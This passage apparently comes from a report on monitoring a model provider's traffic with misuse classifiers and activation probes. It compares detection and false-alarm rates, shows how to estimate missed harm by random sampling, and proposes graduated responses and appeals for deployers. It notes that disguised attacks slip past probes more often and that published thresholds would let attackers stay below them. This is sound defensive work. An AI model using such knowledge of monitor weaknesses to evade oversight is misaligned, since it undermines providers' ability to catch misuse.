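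Flagging 0.05% of 10 million requests would produce 5,000 flags, compared with 181 in the illustration. Even if they included all 100 harmful requests, only 2% of the flags would be correct. Split evenly among 2,000 deployers, the 5,000 flags would come to two or three each a day, or a few minutes' work. In practice, a moderation firm would get far more than an even share.

Reflection AI, which develops the Beam model, built a probe to detect hacking requests. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the probe on long agent sessions and single requests.

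| Classifier | Harmful cases caught | Other traffic flagged | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier in the illustration | 90% | 0.1% | Not specified |
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | 95% of attacks that would otherwise have worked | 0.38% | 23.7% more |
| Two-stage successor (Cunningham and colleagues) | No comparable figure | 0.05% | About 1% more |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Kramár and colleagues) | 91% of short attacks, 79% of disguised ones | 0.3% of coding prompts, 14% of security questions | An extra model call for each request |
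| Gemini probe (Kramár and colleagues) | 91% of short attacks, 58% of disguised ones | 0.7% of coding prompts, 7% of security questions | Less than 1/10,000 of a language model classifier |
| Beam probe (Alfano and colleagues) | 93% of harmful passages in agent sessions, 79% of single requests | 0.56% of coding sessions, 6% of security requests | 0.6% to 4.8% less output |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because some count requests and others count passages or whole sessions. The Beam probe reduced output by only 0.6% when it had its own processor, but that figure doesn't account for adding a fifth processor to the four running the model. When the probe shared one of the four, output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

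Kramár and colleagues used a probe to classify the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although those error rates had large uncertainty.

The threshold can matter as much as the classifier. With a stricter threshold, the Beam probe flagged 0.09% of harmless coding sessions instead of 0.56%, but it caught 68% of harmful single requests instead of 79%.

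The detection rates in the table all come from tests on weapons or hacking. They are weak evidence of how well a classifier would find dangerous advice to patients or letters that blame robbery victims, so a clinic or an insurer would need to test one on its own kind of text.

The share of flags that are right also depends on the assumed number of harmful requests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would not violate the company's harassment policy, even without other safeguards. That leaves 4,660 violations in every 10 million outputs, almost 47 times the 100 harmful requests assumed in the illustration. If that many requests were harmful, about 30% of the single classifier's flags would be right. But an output can violate a harassment policy without doing serious harm, so 100 could still be a reasonable guess for the worst cases.

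### Finding what the classifier missed

Reviewing flags shows how many of them were right, but not how many harmful requests the classifier missed. If reviewers confirm 90 harmful requests in a day, the actual total may have been 100 or 900.

To find out, someone has to read requests chosen at random, whatever their scores. Suppose reviewers read 30,000 and find nothing harmful. If the true rate is p, the chance of this result is:

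(1 − p)^30,000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ 30,000, or 1 in 10,000. The provider can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper limit for any large random sample with no harmful cases.

On 10 million requests a day, that limit still allows 1,000 harmful ones, ten times the number in the illustration. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean requests. But the smaller sample could help distinguish 100 harmful requests a day from 900, because it would contain at least one harmful request about 26% of the time if there were 100 and 93% of the time if there were 900.

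The same caution applies to a classifier that raises no false alarms in a test. At the stricter threshold, three language models that Alfano and colleagues used as classifiers flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. Alfano and colleagues calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 0.12%, which would mean 12,000 false alarms in 10 million sessions.

Reading 30,000 requests at three minutes each takes 1,500 hours. That averages 15 requests and 45 minutes for each of 2,000 deployers, with larger deployers reading more. The deployers could keep the sampled text in their own storage, as some zero retention customers already do, and send the provider only their verdicts. Deployers might be tempted to call everything harmless, so an independent auditor should recheck some of the text.

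The combined sample provides very little information about any single deployer. If a clinic reads 15 requests and finds nothing harmful, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 18%. A clinic that wants to know its own rate has to read far more, preferably focusing on the assistant's responses.

The provider can look for misses with less effort by running known harmful examples through the classifier and counting how many it catches. The result depends heavily on the examples. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the Gemini probe missed 9% of short attacks but 42% of attacks that another model had hidden in a story. Complaints about responses that the classifier scored low can supply examples that the provider hadn't thought to include.

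### Responses short of blocking

Most flags are wrong, so a single flag should almost never restrict a deployer. The provider could respond in steps:

1. After an isolated high score, it sends the deployer the category and record number.
2. If the rate rises past the threshold, it asks the deployer to read a sample and reply within a week, or within a day if the product gives medical advice.
3. If the deployer confirms a fault, it gets time to correct its instructions or change models.
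4. If the fault remains, the provider turns blocking back on for the affected category or feature only.
5. If one end user is responsible, the deployer or the provider restricts that user.
6. If the deployer ignores repeated notices, or a reviewer confirms serious deliberate misuse, the provider withdraws permission for unblocked use or suspends the account.

A crisis service needs a faster process than this, and the provider should agree on one before it lets the service turn blocking off.

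OpenAI already uses several of these steps. Its Astra system card says it may respond to a risky account with more monitoring, stricter blocking or limits on certain capabilities, and may suspend or ban the account in more serious cases. OpenAI can also invite the user to apply for a trusted access programme. These programmes give vetted researchers more help with risky work in security and biology, two of the areas that worry OpenAI most, but they keep monitoring on and still block the most dangerous requests.

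OpenAI can also pause a response instead of ending it. For some higher-risk uses, a probe holds the text back from the user while a separate check tests whether it is harmful. If it isn't, the response continues. A deployer that can tolerate a short delay might use this pause for one category and leave the others in observe-only mode.

The monitor for agents that exceed their instructions runs alongside the agent, so harmful actions can happen before the monitor intervenes. It can pause a conversation, and in some products the user can read an explanation and decide whether to resume. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. The illustration relies mainly on these alerts, since the deployer is usually the one that can fix the problem.

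### What a deployer can see, contest and refuse

A deployer should be able to see all its own records, its coverage and the thresholds that lead to a review. It should also get notice before the provider changes the classifier, and a log of when the provider's staff opened its individual records. Publishing the exact thresholds would help attackers stay below them, so the provider may need to withhold a few of the thresholds for severe misuse.

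A deployer should be able to mark a flag as a false alarm and give a short reason. The provider would keep the original score and report both the raw and the corrected count. A moderation firm could settle thousands of flags at once with one standing note that high-scoring prompts are its customers' posts. The note wouldn't cover high-scoring responses, which the firm should still explain.

Appeals are harder when the provider doesn't have the flagged text. OpenAI warns that, because of its privacy commitments, it can't always give a detailed explanation when it pauses or ends a conversation. In this design, the deployer should keep flagged text in its own storage for 30 days if its confidentiality duties allow. It could then show the text to someone at the provider who had no part in the original decision. If the deployer refuses, the provider shouldn't treat that as proof of misuse.

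A deployer could opt out of several parts. It could refuse to save text for random samples, decline to send codes for individual end users, or give the provider daily totals instead of individual records. Each choice has a drawback. With only daily totals, for example, the provider couldn't examine individual suspicious records during a review.

Coverage reporting reveals nothing about what users wrote, so no deployer should be able to opt out of it. A law firm may still object to having its clients' words scored. The provider could exempt the firm from scoring for a year at a time and list its traffic as unmonitored, so that nobody mistakes missing scores for an absence of harm. The provider should refuse the same exemption to a crisis service.
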